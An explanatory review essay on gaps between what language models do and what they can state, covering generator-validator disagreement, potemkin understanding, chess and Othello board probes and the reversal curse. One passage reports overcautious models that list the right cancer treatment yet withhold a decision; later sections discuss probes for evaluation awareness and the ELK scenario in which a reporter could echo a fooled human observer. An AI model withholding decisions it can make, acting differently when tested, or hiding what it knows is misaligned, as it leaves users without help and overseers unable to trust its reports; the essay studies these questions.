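Writing an answer and picking one from a list are different tests. A writer can choose among many acceptable answers and leave out whatever is uncertain, whereas someone picking from a list has to deal with options designed to mislead. The hypothesis allows for this by comparing models with people, who face the same difference, but that makes it a weaker claim than its name suggests. A model could pick better than it writes and still fit the hypothesis. In the study's image experiments, for example, the image generator succeeded less often than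 the models that matched images to descriptions, and this supports the hypothesis only on the assumption that an average person would draw worse than the generator. The generator and the matching models were also different systems, so the image results don't measure a gap within a single model.

*GuessBench* (2025) reports that Gemini-2.0-Flash produced an acceptable picture of a Minecraft build for 80 of 100 items, but identified what players had built only 40% of the time. The tasks are unequal, because a model asked to draw a castle can choose the most typical one, while a model asked to guess has to interpret somebody else's design.

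### Why a generator and a validator can disagree

Some of the disagreement needn't come from a fault in the model. "What's an example of a noble gas?" has seven right answers. A good validator accepts all of them, but a good generator will write "helium" much more often than "oganesson". A low probability of generating an answer therefore doesn't mean the model would reject it as wrong.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how validator and generator probabilities should be related. They imagine a rational speaker who is unsure which answers are right. Each of the speaker's possible beliefs marks every answer as right or wrong. The validator's probability for an answer y, p_V, is the total probability of the beliefs that mark y as right. When asked for a right answer, the speaker chooses among the answers marked right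 and gives y with probability p_G. When asked for a wrong answer, the speaker chooses among those marked wrong and gives y with probability p_G′.

Now let a be the average chance that the speaker chooses y, given a belief that y is right and a request for a right answer. Let b be the average chance of choosing y, given a belief that y is wrong and a request for a wrong answer. Then p_G = p_V × a and p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × b, and dividing one by the other gives

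p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × (b / a).

A common word is likely to be common in both situations, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume that b/a is close to 1 and drop it. This leaves a corrected score, log p_G − log p_G′. Suppose a model writes "helium" with probability 0.45 when asked for a noble gas and 0.05 when asked for a wrong answer, and "oganesson" with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001. Helium is fifty times as likely as oganesson under either prompt, but each word's ratio between the two prompts is 9, which corresponds to 90% approval.

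The correction was tested on sets of right and wrong responses by measuring how often a right one scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On a set of instruction-following tasks with the open model Gemma-2-9b-it, raw probability scored 57.5% and the corrected score 64.5%. A version that needs less compute, which subtracts the probability of the response without any prompt, reached 81.0%. So on these tasks, much of the apparent gap came from how the generator's preference was measured. On coding problems, the version that needs less compute improved the ranking but weakened the correlation with the validator's scores from 0.34 to 0.22.

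They then trained models so that the generator's corrected scores ranked responses in the same order as the validator's. On the coding problems, this raised the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.22 to 0.76 in a larger Gemma model, and the validator also became more accurate. But the measurements all use fixed sets of responses, many of which the model would never write, so they don't show that the answers users receive get better. The assumption about b/a is also untested, because nobody can compute those averages for a real model.

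The correction matters whenever someone treats a probability as a judgement, but it doesn't explain the models' failures in Li and colleagues' tests, where the validator judged an answer that the model had actually written.

### Reading a probability or asking a question

To find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, an evaluator can ask it directly, or give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

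Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI, on four tasks. The first was to predict the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements of fact and 222 openings of news articles. The second was to prefer a plausible last word to an implausible one, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two used 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the model judged each sentence alone, and in the other it was given both and chose the better one. For every task, Hu and Levy also wrote three prompts that asked for the judgement in words.

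Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking it questions, or better. One of the few exceptions was the smallest model, which predicted words best when given an instruction. The two kinds of measurement agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Seeing both sentences at once helped every model that did better than chance. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a question about language isn't enough to tell whether it has learned the rule.

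The comparison slightly favors the direct method, because the researcher picks the two candidates and compares their probabilities, so the model never has to state a judgment. Hu and Levy also gave no worked examples in their prompts, and they left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI withdrew the option of looking up arbitrary token probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as well. Outsiders could no longer check what probability this completion model, which had played chess so well, gave to a legal move of their choice.

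Researchers also disagree about what the result means. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in its probabilities for sentences and its performance in its answers to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to models, because a model computes the same probabilities every time and extra time or resources can't help it the way they help a person who has misread a sentence. His argument is hard to reconcile with the fact that worked examples and written reasoning change models' answers.

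Later results complicate the advice to prefer probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which asking the model works better, and on those tasks raw probability was sometimes little better than chance. The contrast with Hu and Levy's results is probably due mostly to the test materials. Hu and Levy's grammatical pairs differ by a word or so, so other influences on a sentence's probability mostly cancel out. These influences don't cancel out between two emails of different lengths, and a short, generic email can get a high probability even if it doesn't follow the instructions. Chess moves are more like the grammatical pairs because they are short and similar in form. Even so, a model that represents the rules correctly could give a low probability to a legal move that players hardly ever make.

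### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues named the failure they describe after Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. Their definition starts from how exams work for people. An interpretation f of a concept sorts all relevant statements and examples into valid and invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with f\* on S also agrees with it everywhere, so a few good questions are enough to test a person. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f\* on S but not everywhere.

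The experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing new ones under set constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these items a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly.

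| Task | Published rate, all models | Lowest | Highest | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) | 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) | 40% |

The published classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, so that a rate of 1 means guessing.

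These numbers don't necessarily mean that the models' understanding is hollow. Some students who can define strict dominance in game theory (one strategy is better whatever the opponents do) would still fail to construct a three-player game in which exactly one player has such a strategy, because the construction takes planning and arithmetic, while the definition can be memorized. If applying a concept is harder than defining it, any imperfect student will have a potemkin rate above zero. To show that the problem is peculiar to models, one would have to measure how often people who give correct definitions fail the same items, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not do. They argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made, and they print examples.

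A stricter keystone, a definition plus several correct classifications, predicted further success only slightly better. But success meant getting ten more questions right. A model with the average accuracy of 72.5% would do that about 4% of the time if its errors were independent. This is a very demanding standard for understanding a concept, so falling short of it is weak evidence that the model's understanding is hollow.

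*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes the premise about people, arguing that students do memorize definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. The reply also objects that the doubled rates are inflated, but it wrongly halves all three columns when only the classification rates were doubled. It still treats the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, based on a guess that people would fail less often.

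Another experiment is less open to the complaint about difficulty. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and was then asked in a separate prompt whether the text was an example. This is close to Li and colleagues' test. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained to reason, contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3. But R1 was worse than V3 at editing, so a model can be more consistent without being better at using concepts.

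### Stating the right choice and making another

Singh (2026), in *Scaffolding the Strategist*, looked for the gap between doing and describing in a classic economic problem, where two cafés compete for customers spread over a district and each chooses a location and a price. In three of the eight questions, the model had to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from observed prices or sales. GPT-5.2 graded whether each answer named the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Each model answered 27 times per prompt condition.

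With no special instructions, GPT-4.1-mini named the right principle in eight of the 27 answers and applied it in none. Across all five conditions, it succeeded once in 135 answers. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, named the principle in ten and applied it in five.

The criterion for "carried out" must have been strict, because GPT-4.1-mini averaged 7.7 points out of 10 on one of the three questions, yet none of those answers counted as a success. Doing the calculation is also harder than naming the principle, as with the definitions above. And since the model did not name the principle in 70% of its answers, most of its failures have little to do with a gap between describing and doing.

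Singh reports that GPT-5-mini's gap closed completely when the prompt made it state principles, make predictions and then decide. Seven answers (25.9%) had the right principle, and seven had the right execution. But the same table still lists a gap of four answers (14.8%). The figures are consistent if those four had the right principle but the wrong execution, which would mean that four others had the right execution without the right principle. The number of answers with the right principle had also fallen, from ten to seven.

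Doing and describing differ much less in difficulty when the task is simpler. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures what it calls the *knowing-doing gap* in a game of repeated choices. The model calculates a score for each option from its past rewards and the number of times it has been tried, then must pick the option with the highest score. Once the scores are right, the choice needs no further skill. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran this test with three options. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best option in 13.7% of steps, but in those steps it chose that option only 41.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A version trained as an agent for reading research papers reached 50.3%.

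Written reasoning seems to help larger models act on what they have worked out. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), agents had to recognize that a task needed an outside tool and then call it. The study subtracts how often agents judged wrongly but acted correctly from how often they judged correctly but acted wrongly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for one version of the large Qwen3 model and 2.0 for its reasoning version. As with Singh's totals, a difference near zero could still mean that mismatches in both directions cancelled out.

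Sometimes models don't act on what they know because they are too cautious. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models choosing cancer treatments had the right knowledge but didn't commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The gap was widest in the most cautious models, which might list the right treatment and then ask for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

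The clearest recent case comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 current models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them physically impossible, such as a load above the one at which the beam collapses. The model had to supply several quantities and a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 rejected one of 20 impossible beams, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two. Poor calculation can't explain this, because the models' typical errors were no more than 0.014% when a separate prompt asked for the limit, yet they accepted loads 10% to 30% above it. In 27 replies, Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 stated or printed the violation and still reported "solved".

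Part of this may be a misunderstanding about the word "solved". Three of the four quantities in a beam problem still have valid answers after the collapse, so it is not absurd to label the whole reply "solved". The original problems also left an assumption about the beam's support unstated, and most of the impossible beams become possible under the other reading. Yang and Wang therefore wrote 80 new problems, half of them impossible, that stated the assumption. When the prompt asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs. Gemini was given only the beam problems and rejected all 20 impossible ones. Neither model rejected a possible design. In full answers, both still accepted some of the same impossible designs.

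This is almost purely a format gap, but not every model shows it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original full-answer test, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69.

### Comparison with chess and with people

In 2023, the gap appeared in both directions in chess. Bing continued a game legally but misstated where the pieces were, while GPT-3.5 recited the rules but kept breaking them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects failures like GPT-3.5's to the knowing-doing gap. A model can write a correct algorithm but fail to follow it step by step. In a board game, it may play a move that suited an earlier position and give a plausible reason for it. Having an ordinary program run the algorithm avoids the problem.

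The objection about difficulty applies less to Bing's failure than to the tests in other subjects, because people find it easier to name the pieces than to choose a good move. But a model trained on game records may find naming the pieces harder, because familiarity with similar games can produce a good move but not a full list of the pieces.

People also show gaps between doing and describing. Most English speakers say "the keys are" but can't state the rule of agreement, and many students can state rules they can't apply. Singh cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it, as well as experiments from 1990 in which describing a visual memory made it less accurate. Singh sees a parallel in GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.63 points lower out of 10 when it had to commit to a framework before solving the problem. However, GPT-4.1-mini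 scored 0.21 points higher with the same instruction.

The two studies that contrast models with people use very different amounts of human data. *The Generative AI Paradox* tested people on choosing among answers and on answering questions about the models' texts, but it assumed that they would be nearly perfect at answering questions about their own texts. Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people, although their definition of a keystone depends on which misunderstandings people can have. It is well established that models contradict themselves. They plausibly do so more than a person who had written the same definition or story would, but this difference is mostly unmeasured.

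## What a model's internal activations show that its answers do not

Jenner could not tell from Bing's answers whether it had a decent internal board. With an open model, researchers can instead look at the activations, the numbers that each layer computes to predict the next token. Outsiders could not do this with Bing, so the evidence about internal boards comes from much smaller models, most trained only on games.

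### How a probe works

After each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer works from that list. A probe takes the same list as its input. For the square i of a chess board and the layer l, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l)).

A(l) is the list of 512 activations after layer l, and W(i, l) is a 512 × 13 table of weights. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. To train the probe, Karvonen ran the model on 10,000 games, worked out the true positions, and adjusted W until the right class got a high probability, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Karvonen then tested the probe on another 10,000 games. None of the 20,000 games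 were in the model's training data.

This probe is linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. The position on a chess board is not a weighted sum of the moves, so a probe that reads it accurately must be relying on computation the model has already done. A more powerful probe might do some of that computation itself.

Even a linear probe can classify many squares correctly for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. At least half the squares on a chess board are always empty, and some pieces usually stay on their starting squares. A network with random weights also preserves traces of its input text. Karvonen therefore trained the same kind of probe on untrained copies of the models, where it classified about 75% of squares correctly. A trained model's score should be compared with that figure. Even a muddled position can have high accuracy per square, and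 Bing's FEN would score 89%.

### Othello-GPT

The first well-known board probes were for Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over enemy discs they trap in a line. A game record lists only the squares played, so working out a disc's current colour requires tracking the moves made since it was placed. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then retrained it without the games that began with one particular first move out of the four possible. The rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

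Linear probes did badly on this model, getting at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, but still got about 26% wrong on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation, which is that the earlier probes used the wrong categories. They had tried to classify each square as black, white or empty. When Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty, it reached 99.6% accuracy. The model evidently represents the board relative to the player about to move, so no fixed direction in its activations stands for "black".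 A failed probe, like a failed prompt, may only mean that the researcher asked for the information in the wrong form.

An accurate probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test this for Othello, Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), where a model that relied only on familiar sequences of moves would have had none to use. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results just by adding one of their probe's directions to the activations.

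Othello-GPT's internal board only partly explains how the model chooses moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game of Othello, so a shortcut can identify many of them. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these positions, and the researchers suggest that the model has several mechanisms working in parallel.

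Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But in the original study, results were much weaker for a model trained on about 110,000 games by human players. Its top predicted move was illegal 5% of the time, and even the nonlinear probe got more than 9% of squares wrong. Perhaps models represent the board accurately only when they learn from random games, which would make the finding much less relevant to models that learn from human text.

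### A chess model trained only on game records

Karvonen suspected that there had been too few human Othello games, and trained two models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read and predicted PGN one character at a time, with no information about the rules or the board. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen put at about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by move 10.

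The probe's most commonly quoted accuracy, 99.2% of squares, comes from an earlier blog post, Karvonen (2024), *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, and is for a 16-layer model trained on games that Stockfish played. In the later paper, probes of the two models trained on human games reached 99.1% and 99.6%. As in Othello, the probes distinguished "my piece" from "your piece". A linear probe for white and black pieces reached only 86%.

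A board has 64 squares, so a small error rate per square adds up. If errors were independent, 99.2% accuracy per square would still leave at least one mistake on about 40% of boards (1 − 0.992^64 ≈ 0.40).

| Model | Squares right | Boards with no mistake, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2% | 60% |
| 8 layers, human games | 99.1% | 56% |
| 16 layers, human games | 99.6% | 77% |

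The true share of perfect boards is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together. A probe that puts a knight on the wrong square, for example, usually gets two squares wrong. Even if a third of the boards contained a mistake, the model trained on Stockfish games still made legal moves 99.7% of the time. Some of the mistakes may come from the probe rather than the model, and most of the others wouldn't affect the next move. Keeping track of a rook that nobody is about to use does little to help a model predict moves. If larger models work in a similar way, this could explain part of the gap between playing and answering, because a request to list every piece exposes all of the model's mistakes about the board, while a request for a move exposes very few.

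The probe was most accurate at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, but it did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12 in the 16-layer model. This suggests that the deeper model computes the board state and its move in parallel, rather than finishing the board state by layer 6 and using the remaining layers to choose a move.

The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, although the text the models read gave no ratings. A probe on the 16-layer model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy. The estimate was most accurate at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the model first computes the board and a range of plausible moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it picks.

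To check that the model uses its internal board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. Karvonen then measured how many of the model's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit because the model usually tried to move the missing piece. The edit also blurred the positions of nearby pawns.

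Carlini's absurd game records may have weakened a model's play because it imitated weak players or because it lost track of the board. Karvonen's edits to the skill estimate bear directly on this question. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the 16-layer model scored 16.7% against Stockfish's lowest level, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. Karvonen then took the model's average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised its score to 43.2%. Subtracting the same difference in normal games lowered its score from 69.6% to 11.9%.

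In this small model, at least, much of the weak play after a strange opening was imitation. The model could still play better, and editing its activations, rather than improving the prompt, brought out this hidden capability. Its score after the edit was still well below normal, so it may also have partly lost track of the board.

The comparison that started the argument about Bing can't include these models, because their vocabulary is 32 characters of chess notation and nobody can ask them what is on f3. They show that a network can learn to track a board from game records alone, without being able to describe it. Getting explanations from such a network requires connecting it to a language model.

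### The missing check sign

PGN marks a move that gives check with a plus sign, as in Nd4+. The sign is redundant, since the position already determines whether the king is under attack. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports what happened when Kutasov and Steinberg removed the sign from game records and gave them to Karvonen's 8-layer model. The share of legal moves in reply fell from about 100% to 60%. This was a five-day student project, and Kutasov and Steinberg warned of possible bugs. Yusuf's *Checking out models* reports that a second group got nearly the same result, with 99.3% legal moves when the sign was present and 57.6% when it was removed.

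Kutasov and Steinberg also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They studied 30 features that had seemed to detect check perfectly. In records without the plus sign, these features almost never became active. The features had apparently been detecting, at least in part, the sign itself, which appeared in every record in the original tests.

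The model can work out that a move gives check. When Kutasov and Steinberg stopped the record just before a plus sign, it predicted the sign about 97% of the time. Yusuf therefore goes too far in concluding that the model recognizes check only when the sign is there. The model seems to work out check when the sign is due, and then to rely on the sign when choosing the reply. Kutasov and Steinberg also point out that a model that ignored check entirely would have made even more illegal moves than this one did. The edited records were also misleading, because in all the games the model had trained on, a move without a plus sign did not give check.

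Fine-tuning on 10,000 games without plus signs raised the share of legal replies to 92.2% when the sign was missing. The original training used 16 million games, so the model probably already had most of what it needed. Yusuf thinks the fine-tuning forced the model to develop a new way of computing check from the positions of the pieces, but the group did not examine the activations to confirm this. But after the same kind of fine-tuning on games without x, the sign that marks a capture, fewer than half of the model's moves were legal, whether or not the sign was there.

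### One position reached by two routes

A chess model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 as after 1. Nf3 c5 2. e4, since the pieces end up on the same squares. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and call the test sequence compression. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether a model distinguishes between move sequences that lead to different positions.

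"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board internally. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no memory of the game, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may not differ in their legal moves until many moves later, so a test of whether the model distinguishes them has to look at long continuations.

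Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. A model trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections almost always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe recovered its current location 91% of the time. It had learned the map by these usual standards, but it scored only 0.10 out of 1 for sequence compression. It also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% reduced the share to about 6%. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50 for sequence compression and handled detours much better.

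The results for Othello were similar. The model trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as detours began. Nanda and colleagues made their successful edits to the random-game model, so the best evidence for and against an inner board comes partly from different models.

The compression score is very strict. A pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after the first route but not after the second. The model allows a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%, so a pair fails if a single turn has a probability of 1.1% after the first route and 0.9% after the second. For games played by humans, a model can even be right to treat two routes to the same position differently, because the way players reached a position is evidence of how well they will play from it. The detour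 results are harder to explain away, since a driver with a correct map would find another route.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for similar weaknesses in chess. They trained 24 models and played each against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made illegal moves against this opponent. The one trained in the ordinary way on 16 million human games did so in about 39% of games, and in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. The same model has a very high rate of legal moves in normal games, which is compatible with these failures because the opponent was searching for the worst cases. But the failures show that the model's grasp of the rules is patchier than its normal rate suggests.

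Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the board probe. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves, but it was among the least effective at causing them. Only 19% of the illegal moves it did provoke from the same model would have been legal on the probe's board, so the model usually made moves that this board ruled out. They conclude that in most of their models the board read by the probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move.

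Karvonen's edits seem to show the opposite. The most likely reason they disagree is that Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's edits to the model's representation of the board covered earlier layers, including those where the probe was most accurate. By the last layer, the model may have finished using this representation, so what remains of it may no longer affect the move. Repeating Balogh and Jelasity's attack with a probe on the middle layers would test this.

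### Facts and requirements

When a model can answer questions, researchers can compare its answers with the output of a probe of its activations. Several studies have found information in the activations that the text lacks. Gekhman and colleagues found in *Inside-Out* (2025) that facts present in a model's intermediate activations are often missing from its answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reported that activations can track whether a statement is true even while the model confidently writes something false.

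In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in a more practical judgement, which an assistant that can use tools has to make about what a request requires. They classify requests by whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether the request changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest involves all three.

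Researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using activations from just before the model begins its answer. On 920 new requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the same models were asked to give the labels in words after seeing four examples, they were right 54% to 69% of the time. For the Llama model, the probe was right and the written answer wrong on 29.6% of requests, while the written answer was right and the probe wrong on 3.6%.

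Much of this gap probably comes from the number of labelled examples rather than from what the models know. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had four examples when writing their answers. The labels also follow conventions that a model could hardly guess, such as counting "Find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one. As a control, the study trained a simple classifier on the same 1,600 requests, using only words and fragments of words and no access to any of the four models. It got 86.0%, which was 18 points above the Llama model's written answers and only 8 below the Llama probe. It would have been fairer to compare the probes with models fine-tuned on the same 1,600 examples to write the labels.

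The better evidence that the activations contain something text-only classifiers miss comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request itself gives the number of cables. The probes got all three labels right on 58% to 62% of these requests, compared with 39% for the best text-only classifier.

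Choo and colleagues write that the gap applies to their particular prompt and does not show that the models could never give the labels in words. They did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool. The fall in accuracy on misleading requests shows that the probes depend partly on surface cues.

### When a probe reads the format

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. This is an especially serious problem for work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages and taken high accuracy as a sign that the model can tell the difference. But benchmark questions also differ in format, since many are multiple-choice questions or school-style word problems.

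Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters detects evaluation or only the format of benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the users' messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite users' messages as benchmark items without changing what they asked for, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to recognise the layout.

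Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout reduced the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as a sign that a probe can learn the difference in purpose once layout no longer predicts it. The probe may also have learned to recognise the datasets, because the test items came from the same four sources as the training items. The "conversational evaluation" items were also a weak stand-in, because they were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark and little about them suggested a test. The study covers one model and only linear probes, and Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

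The chess probes are less exposed to this problem because the rules supply exact labels and every position comes in the same notation, but the check detectors show that they aren't immune. A probe trained and tested only on game records also can't show what happens inside a model when someone asks it a question. Explaining the gap seen in 2023 would require a model that can both play chess and answer questions, and a probe that works on its activations in both formats. If the probe found the same correct board in both cases and the model still gave a wrong answer about f3, the error would arise between representing the board and producing the answer. If the board were missing from the activations when the model was asked directly, the question format would have prevented the model from working it out.

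In chess, a simple program can supply the right answers for training a probe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) what to do when people don't have the right answers. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, people will still see it on screen, although the system's activations may contain the information that it is gone. Researchers could train a "reporter" to answer questions from those activations, using cases in which people know the truth. But a reporter that reads off what the system has worked out about the diamond would do no better in that training than one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is wrong, so the training examples can't show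 which one the researchers have built.

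## Training on one form of text and testing another

Ordinary language-model training has the same problem as training a reporter for the diamond vault. A model trained on game records gets feedback on the moves it predicts, but not on how it would answer a question about f3.

### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss is the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the training text. If that text consists only of chess game records, the text before each token is always the beginning of a game record, and the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives at those points. For example, if the next token after "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3" is "d6" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss on that token is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. But "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3. What stands on g1?" is not the beginning of any game record, so the probability the model gives to the answer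 "nothing" does not affect the loss.

Two models could give identical probabilities after every game record but differ when asked what is on a square. One might always answer correctly, while the other always answers wrongly, saying "nothing" for an occupied square and "a white knight" for an empty one. They would play equally well and have the same loss, however low it was. Likewise, training on rule books does not determine how a model will continue a game, so GPT-3.5's perfect recital of the rules did not guarantee that it would follow them.

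Real training text is more mixed than this. It includes annotated games, chess lessons and forum arguments, so some of the tokens the model has to predict belong to statements about the board, though perhaps not many. Suppose one token in ten million answers a question about a position, and the first imaginary model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. Their average losses then differ by (log 99)/10,000,000, which is less than a millionth, so training pushes only very weakly towards the first model.

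Transfer from one form to the other can still happen, even though a low loss doesn't require it. The same parameters process game records and questions, so a network can't set each of its probabilities separately. A model that already computes the board position to choose a move would only have to learn to put that position into words. One shared representation of the board also takes up less of the model's limited capacity than two separate ones. Finally, some texts mix the forms, such as a game record with the comment "the knight on f3 now attacks e5", and training on them rewards a model for connecting moves with words about squares.

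Measuring how much these things matter takes experiments, preferably on models whose training data are known. GPT-4 is a poor subject because OpenAI has said that its data included games by strong players, but not how much writing about positions came with them. Most of the useful experiments therefore use invented facts rather than chess. Researchers train a model on the facts in one form and ask for them in another.

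### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that has learned "A is B" can also produce "B is A". They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a name and a unique description, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name always first, 30 with the description always first, and 30 more that appeared in both orders, as a hint that the order can change. Each fact came in 30 different wordings for each order. The test used new wordings. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

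| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, if training had made the right name more likely but not likely enough to be the model's answer. So the researchers compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data, and found no detectable difference. In 11 of 12 training runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Training the smallest model on a data set about ten times larger didn't help either.

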